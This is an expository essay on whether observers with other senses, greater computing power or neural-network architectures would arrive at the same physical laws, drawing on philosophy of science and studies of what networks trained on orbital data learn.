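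In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman found a weakness in an early version of this view. If we know only that *some* relations among things have a certain structure, we know little more than how many things there are, because anyone can define relations with that structure on a large enough collection. To avoid this, structural realists have to say which relations are the real ones, and they face the same question about naturalness that troubled Lewis. Fresnel's equations are safer than pure structure because they relate measurable quantities, such as the brightness and angle of a beam, so an observer who had never heard of the ether or of fields could check them.

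### One theory or two?

Observers could also agree without realising it, because a single theory can take very different forms. In Newton's mechanics, the force on a ball determines how its velocity changes from moment to moment. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's mechanics, from 1788, leads to a method that compares whole paths the ball could take. Each path has an action, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy at every instant, added up over time. In simple cases like a thrown ball, the real path is the one with the least action.

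Suppose someone throws a ball straight up and catches it two seconds later. One set of candidate paths has the ball at a height of At(2 − t) metres after t seconds, so that it peaks at A metres after one second. For a one-kilogram ball, the action is (4/3)(A² − 9.8A). This is −27.2 for a peak of 3 metres, −32.0 for 4.9 metres and −26.1 for 7 metres, and it is lowest at exactly 4.9 metres. Newton's laws give the same height. The ball rises for one second while its speed falls steadily from 9.8 metres per second to zero, so its average speed is 4.9 metres per second and it climbs 4.9 metres.

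In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) argues that if we can prove two theories make all the same predictions, they may well be one theory in two forms. Such a proof has to describe all the predictions, and the only practical way to do that is through the theories' central concepts, so a short proof has to match up those concepts. If each theory converts into the other without loss, they are probably the same theory. If one has something left over, that part isn't needed for the predictions and may correspond to nothing in the world.

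Quantum mechanics is his example of conversion without loss. Werner Heisenberg's version of 1925 used arrays of numbers and Erwin Schrödinger's of 1926 used waves, but in suitably complete forms either can be turned into the other. Converting Hendrik Lorentz's theory of moving bodies into Einstein's does lose something, because Lorentz's theory predicts the same slowed clocks and shortened rods but adds an ether that is truly at rest. Any steadily moving frame could be the ether's, so no observation can identify the right one, and most physicists concluded that no such frame exists.

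Discarding extra structure is not always reasonable. Norton imagines a geology in which the world began in 4004 BC with all its fossils already in place. To know which fossils to include, its supporters need the ancient history they deny, and the fossils are good evidence for that history. The ether's state of rest, by contrast, is not needed to work out any prediction.

Norton accepts that nothing compels anyone to treat two such theories as one, and Lorentz never did. There is also no agreed test for whether two formulations are the same theory. Willard Van Orman Quine proposed counting them as one if reinterpreting the terms of one turns it into the other, but Magnus, in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, thinks this gives the wrong result in important cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out that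 there is no general guarantee of finding a version that keeps what two rivals share and drops the rest.

In practice, a difference is more than notation if it affects what people can do next. Newton's method handles friction by just adding another force, but the simple form of Lagrange's method does not cover it. Hartle's two forms of quantum mechanics match for slow particles but differ when space and time obey quantum rules. Norton's argument also applies only where someone can prove that the predictions match. Human and alien physics might make the same predictions but be organised so differently that neither side could prove it.

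### Short laws at every scale

Hardly anyone needs the deepest theory to predict ordinary events. Engineers calculate how water flows through a pipe using the water's density and viscosity, without modeling its molecules. They are using an effective theory, which is accurate at one scale and leaves out finer detail.

Particles hopping along a line illustrate why such theories exist at many scales. Under rule A, a particle moves one place left or right at each step, with equal chances. Under rule B, it stays where it is three quarters of the time, and otherwise jumps two places left or right with equal chances. One step is often enough to tell the rules apart, because a particle under rule A never stays put. But the average squared length of a step is 1 under both rules, so the particles spread at the same rate. After 10,000 steps, about two thirds of them are within 100 places of the start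 in either case, and the two crowds look almost identical. At that scale, the rate of spreading is enough to describe the crowd without the details of the hops.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied a hopping model of this kind and a simplified magnet. They calculated how much a slight change in each combination of the microscopic parameters would alter the observable behaviour. Many combinations mattered for observations on the smallest scale, but on larger scales a few still mattered a great deal and the rest barely affected the result. They found that models from many other areas of science also depend strongly on a few parameter combinations and only weakly on the rest. *Invariance before structure* (2026) connects this with universality, in which many different microscopic models share one large-scale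 description.

The mathematics of the hopping particles doesn't depend on anyone's memory or taste, so any observer who looks from far enough away can find the same short law, though the distance still depends on the observer. *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) attributes the compression to "coarse observations", and notes that without observations there is no natural way to measure how far apart two settings of the parameters are.

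The same insensitivity weakens the argument from success. Gabrielse and Venanzoni explain that undiscovered heavy particles should affect the muon's magnetism about 40,000 times as much as the electron's. Because the electron hardly responds to these particles, physicists could predict its magnetism to twelve digits without knowing whether they exist. The prediction's success is therefore poor evidence about what the world is like on the smallest scales, where a fundamental theory would have to apply.

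### If laws are summaries, what are electrons?

Many philosophers who think that laws are summaries also accept scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true and that the things they describe exist independently of minds. Guo argues in *Can Humeans be Scientific Realists?* that these views conflict. The argument is mainly against Loewer's version of the summary view, in which the laws and the fundamental things are chosen together as a package. If the best package depends partly on the observer's abilities and purposes, so does the list of fundamental things. But a realist holds that if Martians' fundamental theory described different objects from ours, at least one of the theories would be false.

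Loewer can answer that electrons exist and have negative charge whatever anyone thinks, and that only their status as *fundamental* is relative. Guo replies that it isn't up to us whether atoms are more fundamental than molecules, since molecules consist of atoms. Saying that the world has two sets of fundamental objects, ours and the Martians', doesn't help much either. If the two sets can affect each other, they look like parts of one larger set that neither we nor the Martians have fully discovered.

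Another reply is Lewis's hope that one summary will be best by any reasonable standard. The success of science might support this hope, but only if physicists actually use the philosophers' standards of simplicity and strength, which Guo doubts. Lewis also avoids the original argument by taking the objects as given and treating the laws as a summary of them. Guo answers that physics does not work in that order. Physicists accepted the electromagnetic field as real together with Maxwell's equations, because the field behaved in ways that the laws for particles could not explain.

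Guo's argument is strongest against the view that objects are independent of us but laws are not. It has less force against structural realism, which Guo mentions as a possible escape because it doesn't require a unique list of fundamental objects. A structural realist can accept that the Martians' theory has fields where ours has particles, but must still expect their equations to give the same value as ours for the electron's magnetic moment.

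## Would a mind with other senses or greater powers need the same laws?

Martians could agree with us about the electron's magnetic moment only if they thought to measure it, and what a species thinks to measure depends partly on its body. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher's *Extraterrestrial Science* treats science as an interaction between nature and the beings who study it, so a change in either can change the result. He expected aliens to ask different questions and use different concepts from ours. Porpoise-like creatures might have an excellent theory of flowing water but none of crystals, and mole-like ones might never think of optics or astronomy. He concluded that we should presume the science of remote aliens to be inaccessible to us.

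A species' body can affect which regularities it studies, but that doesn't imply that two species could study the same thing and reach different laws. A porpoise that studied crystals, for example, would find the same angles between the crystals' faces as we do.

### Other senses

The particle physicist Daniel Whiteson, in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, accepts that our laws seem to hold in distant galaxies, but denies that everyone who lives there must discover them. Johnston (2025), in *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?*, describes beings that Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner imagine, some so small that quantum entanglement is part of their daily lives and others so large that they feel the pull of dark matter. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, suggests that a species that relied on smell would describe the world by how odours drift and spread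 rather than by the geometry that light reveals. A brain a million times faster than ours would register individual photons.

Siegel's *Why aliens might not “speak physics” the same way we do* reports Whiteson's argument that instruments have not freed physics from the senses, because people translate what their instruments detect back into something they can see or hear. They shift infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope into visible colours and play gravitational waves as sound. They also describe a photon as partly a wave and partly a particle, because waves and particles are familiar.

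This is a good point about how people picture physics but a weaker one about its laws, because physicists can put the telescope's readings into their equations before anyone colours the image. Some exotic senses are also unlikely to evolve. Whiteson told the physicist Sean Carroll that an animal would need eyes the size of Jupiter to see by neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything.

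Whiteson's argument from effective theories is stronger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe flowing liquids and gases, and they stop applying to water once it freezes. He told Siegel that only aliens curious about fluids would develop them, and that our theories of electrons and neutrinos may be effective theories of the same kind. *Do aliens do physics?* (Whiteson, 2026) proposes that physics may be a collection of useful frameworks rather than a single description of reality.

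Carroll replied that nature has few useful patches. Like Albert, he thinks that most ways of grouping microscopic states give no good equations. Treating a planet as a single object does, since we can predict its orbit without tracking its roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. Whiteson objected that astronomers have had trouble defining "planet". But calculating an orbit doesn't require that definition, because the same equations work for a boulder. Whiteson himself finds it hard to imagine aliens matching our most precise predictions with a theory that nobody could translate into ours, but he claims that nobody has proved this impossible.

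Translation can be difficult even when both sides know the same physics. Swartz (2001) points out in *Beyond Experience* that Newton's mechanics does not need mass as a basic quantity. Astronomers can define a body's mass by the acceleration it causes at a given distance, which takes only units of length and time. The Earth's mass is then about 4 × 10¹⁴ cubic metres per second squared. Someone who received that number by radio might not recognise it as a mass, but dividing it by Newton's gravitational constant gives the usual 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. Whiteson once showed graduate students the plaque that the Pioneer spacecraft carried for any aliens who might find it. After an hour, the students had made no progress in deciphering it, although humans had designed it.

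Swartz also thinks aliens are no more likely to produce a Newton than a Beethoven. He argues that nobody before Newton imagined a falling object attracting the Earth in return. But Robert Hooke had already proposed in 1674 that the heavenly bodies attract one another. The comparison with music also overlooks that a successful theory of gravity has to fit the motions of the planets, while a composer faces no similar constraint.

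Some aliens might not look for laws at all. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, Whiteson and Warner note that people made good swords and bread for thousands of years without knowing why their methods worked. But even a recipe for steel is a small generalisation, and it helps little with a new metal. Whiteson and Warner accept that understanding speeds up invention, and leave open whether a species could cross interstellar space without that understanding.

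### Ideas that are hard to miss

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued that minds with very different origins would share some ideas, because there are so few simple ones to find. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the simplest Turing machines one by one. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a list of rules. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their data, and most soon repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer.

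Minsky saw this as the origin of counting. He thought that any process similar but not identical to counting would need far more complicated rules, so a mind that tried simple ideas first would find ordinary counting long before any alternative. Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 + 5 must equal 3. The new system works like a clock with six hours and is useless for keeping track of things like sheep.

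But the survey used only one way of writing rules, and that choice affects which machines count as simple. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the choice matters most for very short programs. Whiteson raised a different doubt with Carroll, that beings whose bodies flow into one another might not find whole numbers natural. He cited the philosopher Hartry Field, who rebuilt Newton's theory of gravity without numbers, using relations such as one distance being greater than another. Whiteson admits that the result is neither beautiful nor very useful, so aliens who thought of numbers would have a reason to prefer them.

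Even if every mind learns to count, that doesn't show that every mind would find the same law of gravitation. Minsky called his own arguments "very weak", and thought they might apply only to minds still concerned with survival and with controlling their surroundings. He has a more direct argument about physics. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a mind that did not group features into objects would never see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience. Any mind that learns must therefore find things that stay the same while others change, and physicists look for such things too.

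### Perception for survival

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman doubts that we perceive objects accurately. Natural selection favors traits that help animals survive and reproduce. He argues that animals that see only what matters for survival will replace animals that see the world as it is.

Hoffman and his colleagues support this with mathematical games in which animals with different kinds of perception compete. A simplified version shows how they work. Suppose the amount of water in a place is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and an animal survives only if it picks a place with between 25 and 75. Each animal can see just two colours:

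- The accurate animal sees red below 50 and green above 50. Half of the red places and half of the green ones are safe, so the colours do not help it choose, and it survives half the time.
- The other animal sees green when the amount is safe and red when there is too little or too much. Given two places to choose from, it dies only if both are red, which happens a quarter of the time.

The second animal survives three quarters of the time, so its descendants take over. Hoffman concludes that space, time and physical objects are like the icons on a computer desktop, which help the user but look nothing like the circuits inside. On this view, human physics might describe only how the world appears to humans, and it might appear differently to a species with other needs.

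The winning animal's colours still carry true information, since green means an amount between 25 and 75. It also wins partly because it has only one need. If it also had to find water deeper than 50 to hide in from predators, neither way of using two colours would meet both needs. Four colours, one for each quarter of the range, would meet both because they track the actual amount more closely. Accuracy therefore benefits an animal more when it has more uses for a perception.

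Instruments can also correct the senses. An animal that saw only red and green could lower a marked stick into the water and discover that red covers two different conditions. Similarly, when a straight stick looks bent in water, people can feel that it is straight and use the law of refraction to calculate how bent it should look. Hoffman can answer that hands and measuring sticks are icons too, but he would then have to explain why so many independent methods agree, as Perrin's counts of molecules did. The simplest explanation is that they all respond to something real.

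### Laplace's demon

The other extreme is an observer whose senses miss nothing and whose memory and computing power are unlimited. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect, now known as Laplace's demon, that knows all the forces in nature and the position and motion of everything at one instant, and can calculate the whole past and future from them. Laplace had classical physics in mind, but in quantum mechanics a particle cannot have an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time, and in many interpretations even a complete description gives only probabilities.

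This demon needs no summary of the world's state, so it could do without the gas law. But it still needs the equations of motion to calculate the positions and motions at the next instant from those at the present one.

A different demon might have a table of everything that ever happens and look up the answers. Its table would not help an engineer choose between three beams, because only one of them will be built. To help, the table would have to cover every possible case, and the number of cases grows very quickly with the size of the system. A row of 300 black or white cells has 2³⁰⁰ possible starting patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Rule 54 fits on one line and gives the next row for all of them. A demon with unlimited memory could store the full table, but it would be the same rule written out case by case.

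Either demon could work out a temperature by averaging, but it might never do so, and would then overlook a pattern that many arrangements of molecules share. Dennett made this point in 1981 about Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares. If they don't see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern despite predicting everything correctly.

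The demon could also overlook explanations. In an example from Putnam, a square peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. The demon can calculate the path of every atom and predict that the peg will jam in the round hole. A carpenter can explain why it jams: the peg is rigid and measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Unlike the demon's calculation, which covers only one peg, this explanation applies to wooden and steel pegs alike.

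The demon also doesn't need to identify causes if it only wants to predict. It can work out the state of the world at noon from its state at one o'clock as easily as the reverse, and the equations don't label a dropped match as the cause of a fire. To find the cause, the demon would have to calculate what would have happened without the match, which it has the power to do.

### Why nobody inside the universe could be the demon

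The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 how much computing the universe could have done since the Big Bang. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change from one fully distinguishable state to another at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a kilogram of matter, with E = mc², this is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The matter within the distance light could have travelled has a mass of roughly 10⁵² kilograms, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so the total is around 10¹²⁰ operations. Lloyd also estimated that matter and radiation can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too.

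The table for 300 cells would therefore not fit into all the matter and radiation in the universe. Even if we also count the information that gravity could store, a table for 400 cells would not fit.

A mind inside the universe has only part of this capacity. If it has m bits of memory and everything else has r bits, the universe has 2ᵐ⁺ʳ possible states, but the mind has only 2ᵐ. Many different states of the universe must therefore correspond to the same state of the mind. The mind could still know the actual state of the universe if that state had a short description, such as a simple initial state and the equations of motion. But it would then be using a compressed description. To recover the details, it would have to simulate the universe's whole history with a fraction of the universe's computing power, unless it knew a shortcut.

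Even a mind with plenty of memory and time can fail to predict what a simple machine will do. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a device with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will come on, and the device turns on the other one. A demon outside the universe could easily predict the result, because nobody would enter its prediction. A demon inside the universe will be wrong whenever someone enters its prediction into a working device, even though the laws are deterministic.

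Measurement errors do not fully explain this, because the device could tolerate small errors and act before they grew. The philosopher Jenann Ismael suggested in 2019 that relativity explains it. Some events are too far away for their effects to reach the demon before it makes its prediction, but near enough to affect the device a little later, so the demon cannot know everything that matters. Dorst replies that the demon might guess the missing facts, but that even a lucky guess could not make its announced prediction come true.

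Dorst thinks the view that laws are summaries explains this best. If laws summarise everything that happens, they also summarise the prediction and the device's response to it, so the demon cannot have used the correct summary to make a false prediction. He compares the demon to someone who must guess a melody by playing a note on the same piano, which changes the melody. If he is right, observers' actions help determine the laws, but only as all other events do. His solution also requires that there are no facts yet about the future, which he acknowledges is hard to reconcile with modern physics.

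Those who think laws govern the world can give a simpler explanation. The device never responds with the color announced, so no announcement can be correct. The demon also has to predict its own announcement. Even with the right laws and the right starting state, it must therefore either fail to complete the calculation, which includes its own calculating, or announce something other than its answer. Dorst wants more than a proof of impossibility, but this explanation also identifies where the demon goes wrong. The limit is narrow, since a demon that kept its prediction to itself could still be right.

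### Larger brains

Every mind inside the universe has to compress, but some could compress much less than we do. Wolfram asks what a brain with 100 trillion neurons, a thousand times as many as ours, could do. Human languages have around 30,000 common words, and he thinks a larger brain might handle millions. We could name every detailed pattern of cloud, for example, but we have never needed to. A larger brain could also keep more in mind at once. People can hold about five to seven items in working memory, which limits how deeply they can nest thoughts. They can fly helicopters, but they could not fly quadcopters, with their four rotors, until electronics handled most of the control.

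Longer chains of thought would allow more abstraction. Mathematicians went from numbers to variables, then to functions, then to spaces of functions, each step building on the last. Wolfram expects larger brains to go further, and he in effect counts each new regularity they find as a new law. A mind somewhat more powerful than ours might therefore have more laws than we do, although Laplace's demon could manage with fewer. The networks trained on rule 54 likewise learned more structure before one type apparently found the short rule.

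Wolfram thinks the core laws of physics would stay the same for a larger brain of the same kind, because it would still have limited computing power and a single thread of experience. This prediction depends on his derivations of those laws, which leave out a great deal. His claim that a larger brain would still face irreducible processes is easier to defend. Computing row n of rule 30 step by step from a single black cell takes about n² cell updates, so a brain that calculated a thousand times faster would reach only about 32 times as many rows in the same time.

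Greater precision helps even less with chaotic systems such as the weather. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the air a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Beyond that range, the larger mind would have to use averages to describe the climate, as we do.

Wolfram also argues that there are endlessly many regularities to find, and that human history has led us to only some of them. Two minds much larger than ours could build on different regularities and have less in common than two human physicists do. He expects that such a mind could explain some of its knowledge to us in simplified form, but that we would miss many of its abstractions, as a dog listening to philosophers might recognise only "sit" and "fetch".

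## What do neural networks learn when they are trained on physical data?

Researchers can train neural networks on physical data and examine what they learn, whereas a physicist with a thousand times our neurons is only hypothetical. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training gradually changes these numbers to make the program's predictions more accurate, and researchers don't have to supply concepts such as mass, force or energy. They can then compare the network's representation, meaning the internal variables in which it encodes its data, with the variables that physicists use.

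### Sun-centred angles and nameless variables

An early experiment suggested that networks would rediscover human concepts. In *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks* (2020), Raban Iten and colleagues gave a network the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict both directions at later times. All the information had to pass through two internal variables. These turned out to be combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, as in Copernicus's system, even though the data described the view from Earth, where Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards across the sky.

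The experiment's design favoured Sun-centred angles. Iten and colleagues allowed the network's internal variables to change only by a fixed amount at each step. In their simplified solar system the planets moved round the Sun at steady speeds, so angles measured from the Sun met this restriction, while angles measured from the Earth did not. Any observer who needs variables that change steadily has good reason to measure angles from the Sun, but here the researchers had imposed that requirement on the network.

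In *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2022), Boyuan Chen and colleagues trained networks on videos of moving objects and estimated how many variables each system needed. For a double pendulum, one arm swinging from the end of another, the estimate was about 4.7. Physicists use four variables, the angles of the two arms and their rates of change. When the researchers limited a network to four variables, it still predicted the motion well. Two of the four roughly matched the angles, but the team could not match the other two to any quantity they tried. Restarting the training produced different variables, though the number stayed the same.

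This is what we would expect if the choice of variables is largely a matter of notation. Someone could describe the arms by the sum and difference of their angles instead of the angles themselves, but would still need two numbers. Observers can therefore choose different variables for a double pendulum and still agree that it takes four.

### Good orbits and bad forces

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but his laws did not give the force on it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has gone on to something like Newton's mechanics. Their method has five steps:

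1. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and recorded the positions at regular intervals.
2. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own symbol, which turned an orbit into a string of symbols. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next symbol.
3. They made 100 small data sets. Each gave the value of one simple quantity at 100 points on various orbits, calculated from the planet's true state (the masses and the relative position and velocity).
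4. They trained a separate copy of the network a little further on each data set, which is called fine-tuning.
5. They gave all the copies the same new orbits and compared their answers with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly.

Many patterns can fit a small data set, so how a learner generalises from one shows which patterns it tends to use. If the network had organised orbits by their true states, its copies should have produced similar outputs for planets in similar states.

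The network was excellent at the task in step 2. Its average squared error one time step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves every planet where it is. But in step 5, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict forces. After it had seen 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used a program that searches for short formulas to summarise its predictions. Newton's law says that F is proportional to m₁m₂/r². For one sample of the network's predictions, the program returned

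F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

and for another

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Five samples gave five different formulas. When the researchers did the same with the oracle's predictions, they got Newton's law all five times.

The differences between these five formulas are better evidence that no short formula fitted the network's predictions than that the network contained five alien laws of physics. The formulas would be very bad laws of gravity, since three of the five do not contain the distance r at all. In the first formula above, the force can never vary by more than a factor of two, because the cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1. The five samples also came from the same fine-tuned network and the same set of test orbits, and differed only in which points the researchers drew. If the network had a consistent rival law of gravity that was simple enough for the program to find,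 every sample should have given the same formula.

### Three explanations of a strange representation

When a network's variables or implied laws look strange, there are three possible explanations, and they lead to different expectations:

- **A different but adequate physics.** The network has found variables that people do not use but that work as well as ours. It should then succeed in new situations, and someone should be able to convert its variables into ours.
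- **A patchwork of shortcuts.** The network has learned many rules that each work for some of the training data. It should then fail in situations that the training data did not cover.
- **An artefact of the probe.** The network is less strange than it looks, because the test distorted or missed what it had learned. A better test should then find something more familiar.

The board game Othello provides a case of the first kind. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without showing it a board. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes, they could work out where the black and white discs were from the network's internal variables, but only with a fairly complicated program. Neel Nanda later found that a much simpler method could identify which discs belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. The network had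 stored the board in terms of "mine and theirs" instead of "black and white", and each description can be converted into the other.

For the network trained on orbits, follow-up studies have so far found evidence for the other two explanations instead. One study also found a way to change which laws a network learns.

### Memory and the choice between Kepler and Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first looked for faults in the way the network received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins had its own symbol, so the network had to learn from the orbits that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. They found that the trained network's symbols formed only a rough map of space, on which a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot calculate the accurate distances it needs to calculate 1/r².

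Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found that it worked less well than using symbols. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. They largely fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to cope with imperfect data. It then predicted orbits better than the versions that used symbols.

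Even so, it did not become Newtonian until they also restricted its memory. Suppose a network sees only a planet's present position and the one before it. It can continue the straight line between them, but to predict the next position accurately it also has to allow for the Sun's pull. If a is the acceleration and Δt the time between positions, then

next position ≈ 2 × (present position) − (previous position) + aΔt².

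For example, suppose a planet circles at distance 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. Extending a straight line through its last two positions predicts a next position that is too far out by aΔt², which is 1 × 0.2², or 0.04 units. At twice the distance, the acceleration is a quarter as large, so the correction is only 0.01. A network that gets these corrections right has in effect learned the inverse-square law.

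A network given a hundred of a planet's past positions can also continue the curve without calculating a force, by fitting an ellipse to those positions. Every ellipse with the Sun at one focus satisfies r = p − qx − sy, where r is the planet's distance from the Sun, x and y are its coordinates measured from the Sun, and p, q and s are fixed numbers. Three exact positions are enough to find those numbers, and a hundred let the network average out errors.

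Liu and colleagues used linear probes to check which method their networks were using. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal variables, fitted to match some chosen quantity. The scores below are approximate R² values, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Past positions the network could see | Score for the force | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
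| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two networks with the same design learned from the same kind of orbits, but one had a longer memory. The network with the shorter memory came closer to Newton's laws. The one with the longer memory came closer to Kepler's and predicted more accurately over long periods, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. This result is the most direct experimental support for the idea that an observer's memory affects which regularities it uses, and it goes against the natural guess that a better memory leads to deeper laws.

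The two networks' laws were compatible, though, because Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses for one planet and one star. Every orbit in the experiment had the same central mass, so neither network needed to learn how gravity depends on mass. The difference between the laws would matter if there were a second heavy planet, because its pull could be added to the Sun's, but the orbit would no longer be an exact ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newton-like network would do better in unfamiliar situations like this.

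### Did the test erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) defend the third explanation, an artefact of the probe, in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They argue that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge Vafa and colleagues were looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and used a linear probe to read the force from its internal variables. On 50 sets of orbits with unfamiliar settings, the readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After fine-tuning, the network's own predictions of the force had a correlation of only 0.05. A probe applied directly to the positions reached 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force much easier to read.

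Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had made the network's variables lose some of their information about speed and distance, but not about mass. This was probably because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, while the stars in the original training data had many different masses.

This is a good explanation of the poor force predictions for our own solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five strange formulas less well, because those came from the later test on thousands of simulated systems, whose stars had a wide range of masses.

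Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict a simulated supernova, but none predicted it well, so a linear probe failed to recover the gas's energy, with an average error of about 140 per cent. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent because the network learned during fine-tuning what it had not learned before.

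Vafa and colleagues avoided linear probes because many quantities may be readable from the same internal variables, and a probe does not show which of them the network uses. Formulas extracted with probes also need careful interpretation. In a simulation of turbulent gas, Internò and colleagues recovered E ≈ 1.48P for the energy per unit volume, where P is the pressure and the correct factor is 1.5. For a giant star, they found an extra term that depends on the gas's motion, and they treat its correct units as confirmation. But they had set their search program to penalise formulas with the wrong units heavily, so the correct units are very weak evidence for the term.

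The two sets of results are compatible because a network can contain a fair amount of information about forces and still fail to use it on a new task. A correlation of 0.91 is also well short of the near-perfect match that Liu and colleagues got from a network that had access to only two positions.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a stored quantity by changing it. In the Othello experiment, Li and colleagues altered the network's internal record of a square and left the list of moves alone. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. The equivalent test for orbits would alter the stored force and check whether the planet's predicted path changes.

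### Why patchworks are common

Freeborn offers a definition of understanding that applies to both people and machines. A system understands a property of the world to the extent that it contains a model that tracks the property without just memorising examples, has stable links between the model and the world, and can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions. The definition draws on the view that real patterns are compressible ones and, like that view, allows for degrees. By this definition, a probe's success is not enough to show that a network understands a force. If only an outside researcher can extract the force from the network, the network has the information but does not use it to derive anything.

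Freeborn thinks that neural networks often understand things by this definition, but that their understanding tends to be fractured. Their internal variables rarely match the natural ones, and they use many local rules instead of a few general ones. A small change in the input can move a network from one rule to another and produce a very different answer.

Freeborn gives three reasons why training leads to patchworks. A large network has room for them. Training proceeds by small improvements, which makes local rules easier to find than a general one. And once the errors are small, the usual training objective does not reward a tidier solution. The Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues tested fit this description. When the networks were fine-tuned to draw the board, their drawings often had discs in the wrong places but still allowed the correct set of next moves. The networks had coarse-grained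 the boards, treating two positions as alike if they allowed the same moves, because their original task required only the legal moves.

Extra pressure towards simplicity can lead a network to replace a patchwork with a general rule. In one of Freeborn's examples, a network learns to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. It trains on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon gets those right but fails on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen sums suddenly rises to almost 100 per cent. The rise depends on a penalty for large parameters during training, which plays a role similar to Queloz and Beckmann's λ. According to Freeborn, without the penalty a network goes on memorising indefinitely.

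People can also build the simplicity into a network themselves. Freeborn trained two networks on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date, and reproduced its backward loops but gave no shape for its orbit. The other could only adjust the details of an elliptical orbit. It found an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern 0.093, and a period of 687 days. Freeborn accepts that this network's design already included Kepler's main discovery, that the orbit is an ellipse.

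A patchwork of rules can work well within a limited range of cases. A physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, using habits that would probably fail on the Moon. Those habits are not a rival theory of gravity, and neither are the rules learned by a network that predicts orbits well but forces badly. The network's errors are wrong by anyone's standards, so it does not support the claim that another mind could have different fundamental laws that work equally well.

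### Programs that write down laws

Neural networks can be hard to interpret, so some researchers build programs that state their results as equations. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) describe one that works mainly with explicit symbols and uses a small neural network only to help choose which concepts to try. They gave it noisy data from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, slopes and planets. On average it defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy.

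When a law fails, the program repairs it by adding a term. In collisions between hard balls, it finds that the total kinetic energy stays the same. This fails when a ball is attached to a spring, so the program searches for a simple term to add and finds the energy stored in the spring. It adds terms for gravity in the same way. It can define a ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a spring it hangs from, or by how fast the ball bounces on a spring. Physicists call these gravitational and inertial mass. The program finds that the two always agree and keeps only one.

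Over ten runs, the program found its main concepts in different orders and sometimes by different routes. The laws it found differed from the textbook versions by a factor of 2, which is a matter of convention. These results seem at first to be evidence that independent investigators arrive at the same physics.

But the ten runs were not very independent. Fang and colleagues say that the program starts without prior physical knowledge. They did not give it the concepts of mass or energy, but they did tell it which objects were balls and which were springs, and they supplied positions, distances, lengths and a clock. They also allowed it only algebra and differentiation, which can express Newton's laws briefly. Because every run had the same inputs and mathematics, the results are little evidence of what an observer with different senses and mathematics would find.

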